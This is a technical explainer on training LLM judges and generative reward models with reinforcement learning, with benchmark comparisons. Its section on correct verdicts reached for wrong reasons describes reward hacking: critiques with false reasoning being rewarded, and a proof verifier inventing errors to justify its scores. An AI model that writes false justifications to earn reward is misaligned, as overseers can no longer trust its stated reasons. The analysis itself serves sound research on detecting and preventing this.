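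Jayarao and colleagues also tested Qwen3 4B on a random 20% of the items in M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. The model scored 75.57% without thinking and 84.45% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from categories other than ordinary chat. In the Reasoning category, the score rose from 73.29% to 93.61%.

Thinking sometimes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, but much less often than the reverse. In Chat Hard, the 4B model was right only with thinking on 22.5% of items and right only without it on 4.0%. Thinking also made the model's verdicts more consistent: on a sample of RewardBench, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 23.6% of Reasoning pairs without thinking and 3.6% with it.

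The tests with reference answers come closest to separating the two explanations. If thinking only supplied a solution, a solution from a capable outside model should help nearly as much. For Qwen3 4B, the reference added 8.6 points in the Reasoning category, less than half the 19.0 points that thinking added. The smallest model gained nothing from a reference, though it gained 19 points from thinking. Thinking therefore seems to help a judge use a solution as well as find one, for instance by tracing each answer to the point where it goes wrong. The comparison is imperfect because some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's references may have been wrong, and Qwen3 4B with thinking may solve some of these problems more reliably than Claude does.

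Better solving could still account for much of the gain on JudgeBench. In the toy model with m = 0, Qwen3.5-4B's rise from 65.6% to 84.0% corresponds to a rise in s from 31% to 68%. That improvement is plausible for a small model that can work for up to 4,000 tokens instead of answering at once. A direct test would measure solving and judging on the same pairs, each with thinking on and off.

Turning thinking off may also not stop all reasoning. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines whether a model's no-thinking setting suppresses visible reasoning before the answer. When it doesn't, comparing results with thinking on and off understates the effect of thinking.

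Larger judges seem to gain less from thinking. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that handle images as well as text, including InternVL3.5, whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Thinking improved the 8-billion-parameter models on every measure but helped larger ones little. Gains were greater for reasoning with a checkable answer than for open-ended tasks. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the written explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy items. On hard items, it made weaker judges much less consistent, but some of the strongest stayed as consistent or became slightly more so. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, however, and a strong judge can still benefit from thinking, as GPT-5.6 did when it gained nearly nine points on JudgeBench.

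### Long chains of thought that did not help

DeepSeek trained smaller "distilled" models to imitate 800,000 long chains of thought from R1. The ones built on Llama should be better judges under either explanation, because they write more before the verdict and were meant to learn R1's problem solving. Whitehouse and colleagues compared them with ordinary Llama models of the same size.

| Benchmark (scoring) | Llama 8B | R1-distilled 8B | Llama 70B | R1-distilled 70B |
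|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 32.3% | 30.5% | 48.6% | 46.0% |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 30.2% | 40.9% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| PPE Correctness (one order) | 54.7% | 58.4% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| RM-Bench (one order) | 54.0% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 80.8% |

The distilled models improved on PPE Correctness and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style. They did not improve on JudgeBench, where they scored slightly lower, by nine pairs at 70B and about six at 8B. Those differences are well within the sampling error, so the models did not clearly get worse.

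The scoring rule may explain part of this. The distilled models could have given more correct verdicts in each order but lost the benefit by flipping their verdicts more often when the order changed. To hide a gain as large as the 70B model's 5.4 points on PPE, its flip rate would have to be 16 points higher than ordinary Llama's. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report flip rates for the distilled models. But the distilled models scored higher on FollowBenchEval, which also requires a correct verdict in both orders. That set has 205 pairs and tests whether an answer satisfies several constraints at once, and at 70B the difference is only five pairs.

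The models that generated the answers may matter more. Most of PPE's answers come from weaker models than GPT-4o, so their mistakes are probably easier to find. It is also possible that the distilled models learned to solve problems at length but not to compare the two answers with their own results. The full R1 scored 68.9% on JudgeBench in the same study, so learning to write long chains of thought did not give the distilled models R1's accuracy.

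### What the thinking has to contain

If length isn't enough, the content of the thinking must matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Length Scaling* by training a generative reward model, Mix-GRM, on two kinds of written critique, which they call breadth and depth.

Breadth and depth traces both start from ordinary critiques, which a language model breaks into small units. Each unit names a principle, such as accuracy or clarity, applies it to the two answers, and says which answer is better on that point. For a breadth trace, the researchers sample several independent critiques of the same pair, merge their units, and remove duplicates and the rarest principles, which leaves a long list of criteria. For a depth trace, a model first solves the question itself, then uses its solution to rewrite up to three of the judgments. The solution goes in the first unit, so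 the trace begins with the working.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate 9,000 such traces, then used reinforcement learning on 21,000 further pairs, with a reward that depended only on the final verdict. They trained separate versions on breadth traces, depth traces and the original unstructured critiques. Mix-GRM itself learned from depth traces for correctness questions and breadth traces for preference questions. The scores are averages over the correctness or preference items of five benchmarks, including PPE and RewardBench 2.

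| Training traces | Correctness, after imitation | Correctness, after reinforcement learning | Preference, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 72.2% | 76.4% | 68.9% |
| Breadth | 70.2% | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| Depth | 72.8% | 77.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixed | 73.5% | 78.7% | 72.6% |

On correctness, depth scored 6.2 points higher than breadth and used fewer tokens, about 702 per judgment against 824, so the extra criteria made judgments longer and less accurate. Jayarao and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Qwen3 4B a written list of criteria instead of letting it think. Its score rose from 84.19% to 95.34% on safety, but only from 77.06% to 78.52% on reasoning.

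The advantage of depth over unstructured critiques is much smaller, at 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning added 4.2 points to the unstructured version and 4.9 to the depth version, but only 1.3 to the breadth version. A judge that writes unstructured critiques can start solving the question if that earns more reward. One trained to list criteria may rarely try to solve it, which would leave little for the reward to reinforce. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a checklist makes judges less accurate on correctness than that a judge needs a special format for its solution. Many of the items are also easier than JudgeBench pairs.

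One question in the paper is which of several reactions is most likely, based on oxidation-reduction potential. The correct answer picks the reaction in which zinc displaces silver. The wrong answer discusses the options at greater length and picks one in which magnesium displaces potassium, although potassium is the more reactive metal. The breadth judge rewards the wrong answer for covering every option and giving more detail. The depth judge first works out the reaction itself, gets zinc and silver, and chooses the answer that matches. Solving first can mislead a judge when the comparison is a matter of preference. When a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, the depth judge concentrates on the history and prefers a detailed reply in English, while the breadth judge flags that reply as being in the wrong language.

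Mix-GRM has to choose between these styles itself, because the input doesn't indicate the type of question. It used the intended style on 73% of the test items after imitation and 95% after reinforcement learning. The reward did not depend on style, so the model moved towards solving first on correctness items because this led to more correct verdicts, though the imitation stage had already started that shift.

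## How is a reward model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict?

Mix-GRM was trained first to imitate written critiques and then with a reward that depended only on its verdicts. In 2025, several groups had already built their whole method around this second stage, which requires no good critiques to imitate and no one to grade the critiques the model writes.

### Earlier ways to get a critique

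The simplest way to make a model reason before its verdict is to prompt a chat model to explain itself first. This takes no training, but it doesn't teach the model to write explanations that lead to correct verdicts.

A second way is to fine-tune the judge on critiques from a stronger teacher model. The teacher critiques pairs whose winner is known, the developer keeps the critiques that end in the correct verdict, and the judge learns to reproduce them word by word. In a variant that Whitehouse and colleagues describe, the judge learns from its own critiques, filtered similarly.

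A third way trains the judge on pairs of critiques, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO). Both critiques in a pair compare the same two answers, but one ends in the correct verdict and the other in the wrong one. Training makes the judge more likely to produce the first critique relative to the second.

Xu and colleagues built fine-tuning and DPO training sets to compare with their own method. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 20 critiques of each pair of responses. They used the critiques with correct verdicts for fine-tuning, and each DPO example contained one correct and one incorrect critique. When all 20 verdicts were the same, there was nothing to contrast, so they trained the judge on the verdict alone. Both methods made their 7-billion-parameter judge less accurate on JudgeBench. Xu and colleagues suggest that Llama's critiques were too unlike the judge's own writing, and that Llama's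 ability limited how good the judge could become.

EvalPlanner, which Saha and colleagues at Meta published in early 2025, is the best-known judge trained with DPO. It writes an evaluation plan, carries it out step by step, and then gives a verdict. For the jaw question, the plan might be to work out which way each muscle pulls and check each answer against that. Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner with two rounds of DPO on 22,000 pairs of answers.

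DPO learns from critiques that the developer collected before the round began. As the judge changes, it may stop writing critiques like those, and its new mistakes never appear in the data. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling critiques from the current model throughout training.

### What GRPO does with a verdict

If the developer knows which of two answers is better, a simple rule can check the reward model's verdict, as DeepSeek checked R1's answers during training. No simple rule can check the critique that way, but it can be treated like the reasoning that leads to an answer. This works even for requests with no single correct answer, such as a request for a poem, as long as the developer has some way of knowing which response is worse.

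The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model would do on average. GRPO gets that estimate from a sample instead. The model writes G outputs for the same input, and output i receives a reward R_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R_1, …, R_G) / (standard deviation of R_1, …, R_G).

Every token in the output gets this same advantage. Let r be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the output was sampled. Training then maximises the average over all tokens of

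min(r·A_i, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·KL.

The clip removes any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a fraction ε in the rewarded direction. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily to penalize that distance.

Suppose a judge writes five critiques of one pair, and four reach the correct verdict. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and the wrong one gets −2. If only one of the five is correct, it gets +2 and the others get −0.5. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

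The number of samples therefore matters. A judge that is right 90% of the time on a pair will be right every time in 59% of cases if it is sampled 5 times, but in only about 3% if it is sampled 32 times.

The formula also makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, provided every output has a readable verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues compared versions with and without a penalty for wrong verdicts. The version with the penalty judged 10 more of the 350 pairs correctly on JudgeBench, but 13 fewer of the 205 on FollowBenchEval. If they normalised the rewards in the usual way, most of this is probably chance variation between training runs, and other small differences between recipes may also be chance.

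JudgeLRM was an early judge trained with GRPO. According to Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning gave better judges than fine-tuning in the JudgeLRM experiments, but these used only two benchmarks, neither of them about reasoning.

### J1: training on synthetic pairs

J1, from Whitehouse and colleagues, uses the same 22,000 pairs of answers as EvalPlanner, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of online reinforcement learning against DPO. No human compared the answers in these pairs, of which 17,000 start from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers.

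To make a losing answer for a WildChat request, a language model writes a "noisy" variant of the request and then answers the variant. That answer can be fluent but miss something the user wanted. For example, if the user asks for a vegetarian lasagne for four, the variant might leave out "vegetarian". For a MATH problem, the losing answer is a sampled solution that ends in the wrong result.

The WildChat labels assume that an answer to the altered request is worse, but it could occasionally be better. These pairs also seem better suited to teaching a judge to notice a missed instruction than a false step in an argument. Only the MATH pairs, 23% of the total, have labels based on a known solution.

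J1 prompts the judge to think first by setting out its criteria, comparing the answers and writing a reference answer where that helps. It samples five outputs per prompt. The two main models start from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the pairwise versions settle at around 500 tokens of thinking. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried EvalPlanner's plan-and-execute prompt and a reward for correct formatting, but neither made a clear difference. A bonus for more varied output made the text longer and more repetitive.

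Each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch, which allows two kinds of reward. The correctness reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to single-order accuracy. The consistency reward is 1 only if the judge is correct in both orders, which corresponds to consistent accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore gets no consistency reward.

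The main J1 models use only the correctness reward. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the consistency reward in a separate 8B version, and its effect is clearest on PPE's correctness pairs. After training on one random order per pair, the judge flipped its verdict on 36.7% of these pairs when the answers were swapped. Training on both orders left the flip rate almost unchanged at 36.8%, but the consistency reward lowered it to 28.7%. Single-order accuracy stayed between 58% and 59% in all three versions, so the consistency reward made the verdicts steadier without making the judge better at identifying the correct answer.

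Another version of J1 reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. The answers have no labelled scores, so the training signal has to come from the pairs. The model scores the two answers in a pair separately and earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. Both critiques share this reward, even though neither mentions the other answer. An accurate critique of the better answer can go unrewarded because the model overrated the worse one, although such cases should average out over many samples.

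Training cut the 8B model's ties on JudgeBench from 26.9% to 8.0%. The model tends to give the two answers closer scores than a J1 version that scores both together does, perhaps because it never has to compare them.

### J4R: linking the two orders

When a training set contains both orders of a pair, ordinary GRPO treats them as two unrelated inputs. Xu and colleagues designed a variant for their judge J4R that links them, called Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO). It samples half of the critiques with the answers in one order and half in the other. Each critique's advantage is then the sum of two terms:

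A = (R − mean over both orders) / (standard deviation over both orders) + (R − mean within its order) / (standard deviation within its order).

In an example with four critiques per order, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Three critiques reach the correct verdict in order 1, and one does in order 2. The mean reward is 0.75 in order 1 and 0.25 in order 2, with a standard deviation of 0.433 in each. Over all eight critiques, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

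| Critique | Across both orders | Within its order | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, correct (three) | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Order 1, wrong (one) | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Order 2, correct (one) | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Order 2, wrong (three) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The single correct verdict in order 2, the harder order for this judge, gets the largest push upwards, and the single wrong verdict in order 1 gets the largest push downwards.

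These differences come entirely from the within-order term, and ordinary GRPO would produce them too. The term across both orders matters most when the judge has a fixed preference for one position. If it always picks the first answer, all four critiques are correct in order 1 and all four are wrong in order 2. The rewards within each order are identical, so ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. But across all eight critiques, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. These values reinforce and penalize a general habit of picking the first answer equally, so the judge can improve only by using the content of the answers.

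When Xu and colleagues trained the judge with only the term across both orders, its accuracy on JudgeBench did not change. In the example, that term alone would give every correct verdict +1, so the rare success in the harder order would count no more than the easy ones.

With both terms, EIS-GRPO improved consistency more than the alternatives did. The initial judge chose the same answer in both orders on 68.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 73.4% when the correct answer came first in half of the training pairs, and to 77.7% when training included every pair in both orders, which doubled the training time. EIS-GRPO reached 81.1% without the extra time.

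J4R's reward also adds 0.5 if the output follows the template and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't. A well-formatted wrong verdict therefore scores 0.5, the same as a badly formatted correct one. Once the judge always follows the template, the formatting term is constant and no longer affects the advantage.

J4R is trained on about 10,000 pairs of answers to questions from MATH and ReClor, a set of logical reading questions from standardised tests. Three models answered each question 20 times, and Xu and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so all of J4R's training concerns correctness, unlike J1's. ReClor's validation questions also supply about a fifth of the pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench, so part of that test closely resembles the training data. J4R samples 32 critiques per pair, 16 in each order. One version starts from CompassJudger-7B, which was already a trained judge,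 and another from Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model.

### Principles, solutions and criteria

The other methods also use GRPO with a reward for the verdict. They differ mostly in what the judge writes before its verdict and in what it has learned before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Starting model | Training data | Input | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | Llama 8B and 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | two answers | none (DPO on critiques) |
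| J1 | Llama 8B and 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | two answers | 1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0 |
| J1, single answers | Llama 8B and 70B | 22,000 synthetic pairs | one answer | 1 if the winner scores higher, otherwise 0 |
| J4R | CompassJudger-7B or Qwen2.5-7B | about 10,000 pairs with known solutions | two answers | 1 if correct, plus or minus 0.5 for format |
| DeepSeek-GRM | mainly Gemma-2-27B | 237,000 items | one or more answers | +1 if the best answer scores highest, otherwise −1 |
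| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 or R1-distilled Qwen, 7B to 32B | up to 98,000 preference pairs | two answers | +1 if correct, otherwise −1 |
| Reward Reasoning Models | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B and 32B | about 420,000 pairs | two answers | +1 if correct, otherwise −1 |

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles for each question, such as what a good answer should contain. It then writes a critique based on those principles and gives each answer a separate score from 1 to 10. When there are several answers, it reads them together, so unlike J1's single-answer version, it can compare them before scoring.

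In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge with principles it had written itself. Its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category stayed about the same (75.9%, against 76.1% without principles), but rose to 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to the correct scores. This filter used the correct labels, so part of that small gain could come from selection. They concluded that a reward model had to learn to write good principles, and they trained theirs to write the principles and the critique together, with one reward for both.

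Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates critiques sampled from existing models. Liu and colleagues discarded critiques with wrong scores, and they dropped items on which every sample was correct because those were too easy. For items on which the models rarely found the winner, Liu and colleagues also sampled critiques with the winner given in the prompt. These critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, since a model given the winner doesn't need to work out the problem to reach the right verdict.

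At test time, DeepSeek-GRM can write several sets of principles and critiques and add up the resulting scores. A second model, the meta reward model, rates each critique with a single number, and only the scores from the higher-rated critiques count toward the total. The meta reward model was trained on examples labelled by whether the scores had picked the correct winner.

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem and then compares both answers with its solution. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria and explains why it chose them. This split is close to Mix-GRM's depth and breadth, but RM-R1's prompt specifies the two types and what the judge should do for each.

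RM-R1 learns this procedure from a teacher model before any reinforcement learning. The teacher, either OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received about 8,700 pairs with their correct verdicts and wrote reasoning to justify each verdict. This is the same sort of hint that led to shortcuts in DeepSeek's data. Chen and colleagues skipped this stage for the versions built on R1-distilled Qwen models, because those models had already learned to reason at length.

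*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also starts from R1-distilled models and uses no judging traces written by a teacher. Its roughly 420,000 training pairs include 180,000 built from questions with checkable answers. For another 80,000, GPT-4o chose the winner, so the reward on these pairs trains the judge to agree with GPT-4o even when GPT-4o is wrong. About one in eight of the 32B model's training examples came from the checkable pairs, while the stated mixture for the 7B model contains none.

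These judges compare only two answers at a time, but reinforcement learning often needs a reward for each of many answers. The same paper describes two ways to handle larger sets. In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of answers, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. With 32 answers this takes 496 comparisons, though a sample of them can suffice. If the developer needs only the best answer, a knockout tournament can find it with 31 comparisons.

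### Is a teacher needed first?

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough and that the judge should first imitate a teacher, but their results support this only for some kinds of question. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-32B and tested them on RewardBench, where reinforcement learning alone raised the average over the four categories from 85.8% to 89.5%, and the full method reached 91.4%.

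In the Reasoning category, the same step raised the model's score from 86.3% to 94.4%. Adding the sorting by question type and the instruction to solve first raised it to 96.3%. The full method, which also uses the teacher's traces, scored 95.2%. The traces helped mainly in ordinary chat, where reinforcement learning had made the judge worse.

Reinforcement learning also raised DeepSeek-GRM's average over several benchmarks from 66.1% to 68.7%, even when the model was not trained to imitate sampled critiques. With that imitation, the average reached 69.9%. Imitating a teacher may still make training more stable. When Chen and colleagues trained a 14B model without a teacher, the reward fell sharply near the end, while the run that began with imitation improved smoothly.

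The gain might come from the labelled pairs rather than the reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* tests this with DirectJudge, a judge that has the same starting model and training data but gives its verdict immediately. In RewardBench's Reasoning category, the 32B reasoning judge scored 98.3% and DirectJudge scored 90.9%. But on safety questions, the 7B reasoning judge did worse than the 7B DirectJudge.

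### A correct verdict for the wrong reason

All these methods base the reward on the verdict, so training reinforces a critique that leads to a correct verdict even if the critique is false. Checking the verdict is a weaker test than checking the answer to a math problem, because a judge with only two options will often be right by luck.

Suppose 40% of a judge's critiques are sound and always reach the correct verdict, while the other 60% are unsound and reach it half the time. Out of 100 critiques, 70 are rewarded, and 30 of these (43%) are unsound. If the model instead had to produce a numerical answer that unsound reasoning gets right only 2% of the time, about 3% of the rewarded outputs would be unsound.

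Training would still favour sound critiques, since they are rewarded twice as often, so luck mostly adds noise. A bad reason that reliably predicts the label does more lasting harm. If losing answers in the training data tended to be shorter, a judge could earn rewards by preferring longer answers while writing critiques about accuracy. More samples would not correct this, because preferring longer answers would still be rewarded.

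An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a critique can reach the preferred verdict even when part of its reasoning is doubtful. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version of the RM-R1 judge trained without a teacher prefers the first answer for its clear organisation and wide range of symptoms. RM-R1 gives accuracy the highest weight and picks the second answer, the labelled winner. One of its reasons is that the first answer lists vision loss, which it calls untypical of the disease. But vision loss is a recognised complication, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. In training, this critique would have earned the full reward, which would have made every token in it more probable, including the doubtful criticism.

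Critiques can also be accurate without any reward for accuracy. One of J4R's test questions asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. The wrong answer includes only 21, and J4R's critique correctly identifies 49 as missing. But the other answer lists both bases, so the judge could have found the error by comparing the two answers without solving the problem.

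DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model rates critiques, but its training labels depend on whether the scores ranked the best response highest. It can therefore learn to give high ratings to any kind of critique that tends to accompany a correct verdict, even if the critique is false.

### Rewarding the critique itself

One alternative is to reward useful critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic writes feedback on a faulty program, and another model revises the program. The critic is rewarded if the revised program passes the tests. A vague or false criticism is less likely to lead to a working program, so the reward depends on more than a choice between two options. However, the revising model may find the error without the feedback, or fail to use good feedback. The method also needs a test for the revised answer.

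DeepSeek checked the content of critiques more directly in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which concerns mathematical proofs. A verifier reads a proof, describes any problems it finds and scores it. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and inventing an error to justify it.

To prevent this, DeepSeek added what it calls meta-verification. A second model reads the proof and the verifier's analysis, then assesses whether the problems described exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplies the verifier's reward by this assessment, so a correct score supported by an invented error earns little. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM's filter, the second model was trained on experts' ratings of the analyses themselves.

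The same approach could in principle work for pairs of answers, with a reward only for a correct verdict whose stated reasons are sound. It would cost more than J1's recipe, which produces labels automatically, because experts would first have to read and rate critiques. The second model would also make mistakes, and a judge trained against it could learn to write false critiques that the model rates as true.

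## How much accuracy does that training add on hard pairs?

Reinforcement learning increased consistent accuracy on JudgeBench by roughly 8 to 13 points in the four cases with a before-and-after comparison. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 raised Llama 8B from 32.3% to 42.0% and Llama 70B from 48.6% to 60.0%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, J4R raised CompassJudger-7B from 49.14% to 56.86%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model without judge training, from 38.86% to 52.29%.

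Older training methods did worse from the same starting points. CompassJudger-7B fell to 42.86% after fine-tuning on a teacher's critiques and to 46.57% after DPO, even though the critiques covered the same pairs J4R learned from. EvalPlanner, which used DPO on J1's training pairs, scored 30.3% at 8B, slightly below the untrained model. At 70B it scored 56.6%, a gain about 70% as large as J1's. Online reinforcement learning got only 12 more of the 350 pairs right.

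The J4R comparison probably makes fine-tuning and DPO look worse than they are. The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, scores 38.84% on ReasoningJudgeBench, only about one point above CompassJudger-7B, the judge it taught. The drop after DPO is also only nine pairs, which could be chance.

J4R improved mainly on knowledge (from 70 to 85 of 154 pairs correct) and reasoning (from 45 to 53 of 98). In mathematics it got one fewer pair right, despite having trained on MATH questions. Training on correctness alone also lowered CompassJudger-7B's score on HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety, from 83.26% to 77.83%.

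### Steadier verdicts or better ones?

Much of these gains could come from fewer verdict flips, so accuracy averaged over both answer orders better shows whether the judge picks the correct answer more often. Untrained Llama 8B was right on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 54.9%. J1 scored 63.1% and 51.4%, an average of 57.3%. The average rose by only 2.4 points, while consistent accuracy rose by 9.7.

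J4R shows the same pattern. The table's averages for J4R are consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, which assumes every verdict was readable.

| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 32.3% | 54.9% |
| EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | 30.3% | 50.5% |
| J1 8B | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 45.4% | 58.5% |
| CompassJudger-7B, before training | 49.1% | 64.7% |
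| the same, after fine-tuning | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| the same, after DPO | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| the same, after ordinary GRPO | 52.0% | 65.3% |
| J4R (from CompassJudger-7B) | 56.9% | 66.3% |

With 350 pairs, gains of 1.6 or 2.4 points in the average are too small to distinguish from chance. On the larger ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R's average rose from 53.4% to 54.8%, while its consistent accuracy rose by more than seven points. All the training methods that Xu and colleagues applied to CompassJudger-7B left it between 53% and 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

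The steadiness is still useful when some pairs can be left undecided. Running J4R in both orders and discarding contradictions leaves a verdict on 81% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 69% before training, and about 70% of those verdicts are correct both before and after training. Someone who needs a verdict on every pair gains very little from the training.

Asking a judge for scores has a similar effect to training it. When Whitehouse and colleagues had untrained Llama 8B score one answer at a time, its JudgeBench accuracy rose from 32.3% to 46.3%, a larger gain than J1's pairwise training produced. Training the model to score single answers raised accuracy to 57.7%, but much of this second gain came from producing fewer ties. With half credit for each tie, accuracy was 59.8% before training and 61.7% after.

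PPE's much larger set of correctness pairs provides better evidence of improved judgment. With each pair judged in only one order, J1 training raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 54.7% to 59.2% and Llama 70B's from 65.7% to 72.9%. The 70B model gained most in mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%, probably because 5,000 of its training pairs came from MATH problems. It also gained between 4.7 and 6.9 points on the other four parts, so some of what it learned carried over to subjects outside its training set.

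Larger models may have more ability for this training to bring out. Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1's relative improvement, averaged over three benchmarks, grew with model size from 7B to 14B to 32B. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report Llama 70B's flip rate on JudgeBench before training, so it is unclear how much of its 11.4-point gain there comes from better judgment.

### How far are trained judges from general reasoning models?

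J1 also reports results for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as prompted judges. On JudgeBench, o1-mini scored 64.2% and R1 scored 68.9%, compared with 60.0% for J1 70B. Training closed a little over half of the gap between Llama 70B and R1, and about a quarter of the gap between Llama 8B and R1. On PPE's correctness pairs, J1 70B scored 72.9%, above o1-mini (71.3%) but below R1 (76.5%).

J1 70B beat R1 on RewardBench, 93.3% to 90.6%, because it did better on subtle chat comparisons and safety. R1 still led in the Reasoning category. This pattern fits J1's training data, more than three quarters of which came from ordinary user requests.

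J4R is much smaller and learned only from correctness pairs. With the same prompt, it scored more than six points above GPT-4o on JudgeBench, but 18 points below R1 and 27 below o1.

Starting from a model that already reasons at length seems to help. The 32B judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*, which was trained from an R1-distilled Qwen model, averaged 80.7% in a single order on PPE's general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science parts, compared with 77.0% for J1 70B. The paper's 7B judge averaged 70.3%, mostly because it scored 88.0% in mathematics. Both of the paper's judges also had about twenty times as many training pairs as J1, so the starting model may not explain all of the improvement.

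Newer general models have overtaken the judges of 2025 without any judge training. Subramanian reports that Qwen3.5-4B with thinking scored 84.0% on the 350 JudgeBench pairs, with each pair shown in one order, while J1 70B averaged 70.8%. Qwen3.5-4B may have already seen some of the pairs, but even so, a developer with a 2024 chat model would probably gain more from replacing it than from training it to judge.

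### Do generative reward models beat scalar ones?

Developers prefer generative reward models partly because they can gain from repeated sampling, which scalar models cannot. Liu and colleagues also want a model that can take one, two or many answers. Chen and colleagues argue that scalar models may be limited on difficult questions because they don't reason in intermediate steps, and that nobody can see why they prefer an answer.

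DeepSeek trained a generative and a scalar reward model, each with 27 billion parameters, on 237,000 items. The scalar model did better on every part of PPE's correctness pairs.

| Part of PPE Correctness | DeepSeek-GRM-27B (generative) | DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8% | 68.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68.8% | 73.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6% | 56.8% |
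| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1% | 68.8% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.8% | 66.0% |
| Average | 59.8% | 66.7% |

Coding accounts for more than half of the difference in the averages. The scalar model scored 68.8% on coding, almost exactly what always picking the shorter program would probably have scored (69%). Another scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 69.1%. Perhaps both learned to favor short programs rather than to find bugs. Without coding, the scalar model's average lead shrinks from 6.9 points to about 4.

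Repeated sampling helped the generative model, DeepSeek-GRM, but even with 32 samples filtered by the meta reward model it reached only 63.2%, 3.5 points below a single pass of the scalar model. It scored higher than the scalar model on two general tests of reward models, RewardBench (86.0% against 81.7%) and RMB (69.0% against 57.9%).

The argument from flexible input is an argument against pairwise judges, because a scalar model can score any number of answers separately, whereas the main versions of J1, J4R and RM-R1 need exactly two. A generative model offers some transparency because it produces reasons that a person can check, but a correct verdict can come with a false reason.

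The argument about difficult questions has better support. On RM-Bench, the R1-distilled 32B version of RM-R1 scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models. Size also matters here, as both 7B versions of RM-R1 averaged less across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB (73.9% and 69.2%) than the scalar Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (77.5%) in Chen and colleagues' own table.

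An experiment in *Reward Reasoning Model* suggests that a scalar model can match a reasoning judge on a standard benchmark and still be much worse at picking correct answers from a large set. The scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 98.1% in RewardBench's Reasoning category, and the paper's own 32B reasoning judge scored 98.3%. The two then had to pick one answer from 32 candidates for each question in three parts of PPE. The scalar model picked correctly 55.8% of the time and the reasoning judge 77.4%. In mathematics, the figures were 56.3% and 89.8%. Picking from 32 candidates is harder because a single wrong answer with an inflated score can make the pick wrong. It is also closer to how developers use reward models.

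The closest comparison on JudgeBench is between two evaluators built on Llama 3.1 8B. Skywork's scalar model scored 62.29% in tests by Tan and colleagues, and J1's single-answer version, which writes out its reasoning, scored 61.7% with half credit for ties. Written reasoning brought no visible advantage on the hardest pairs at this size, though the two models were trained on different data.

### Small judges in 2026

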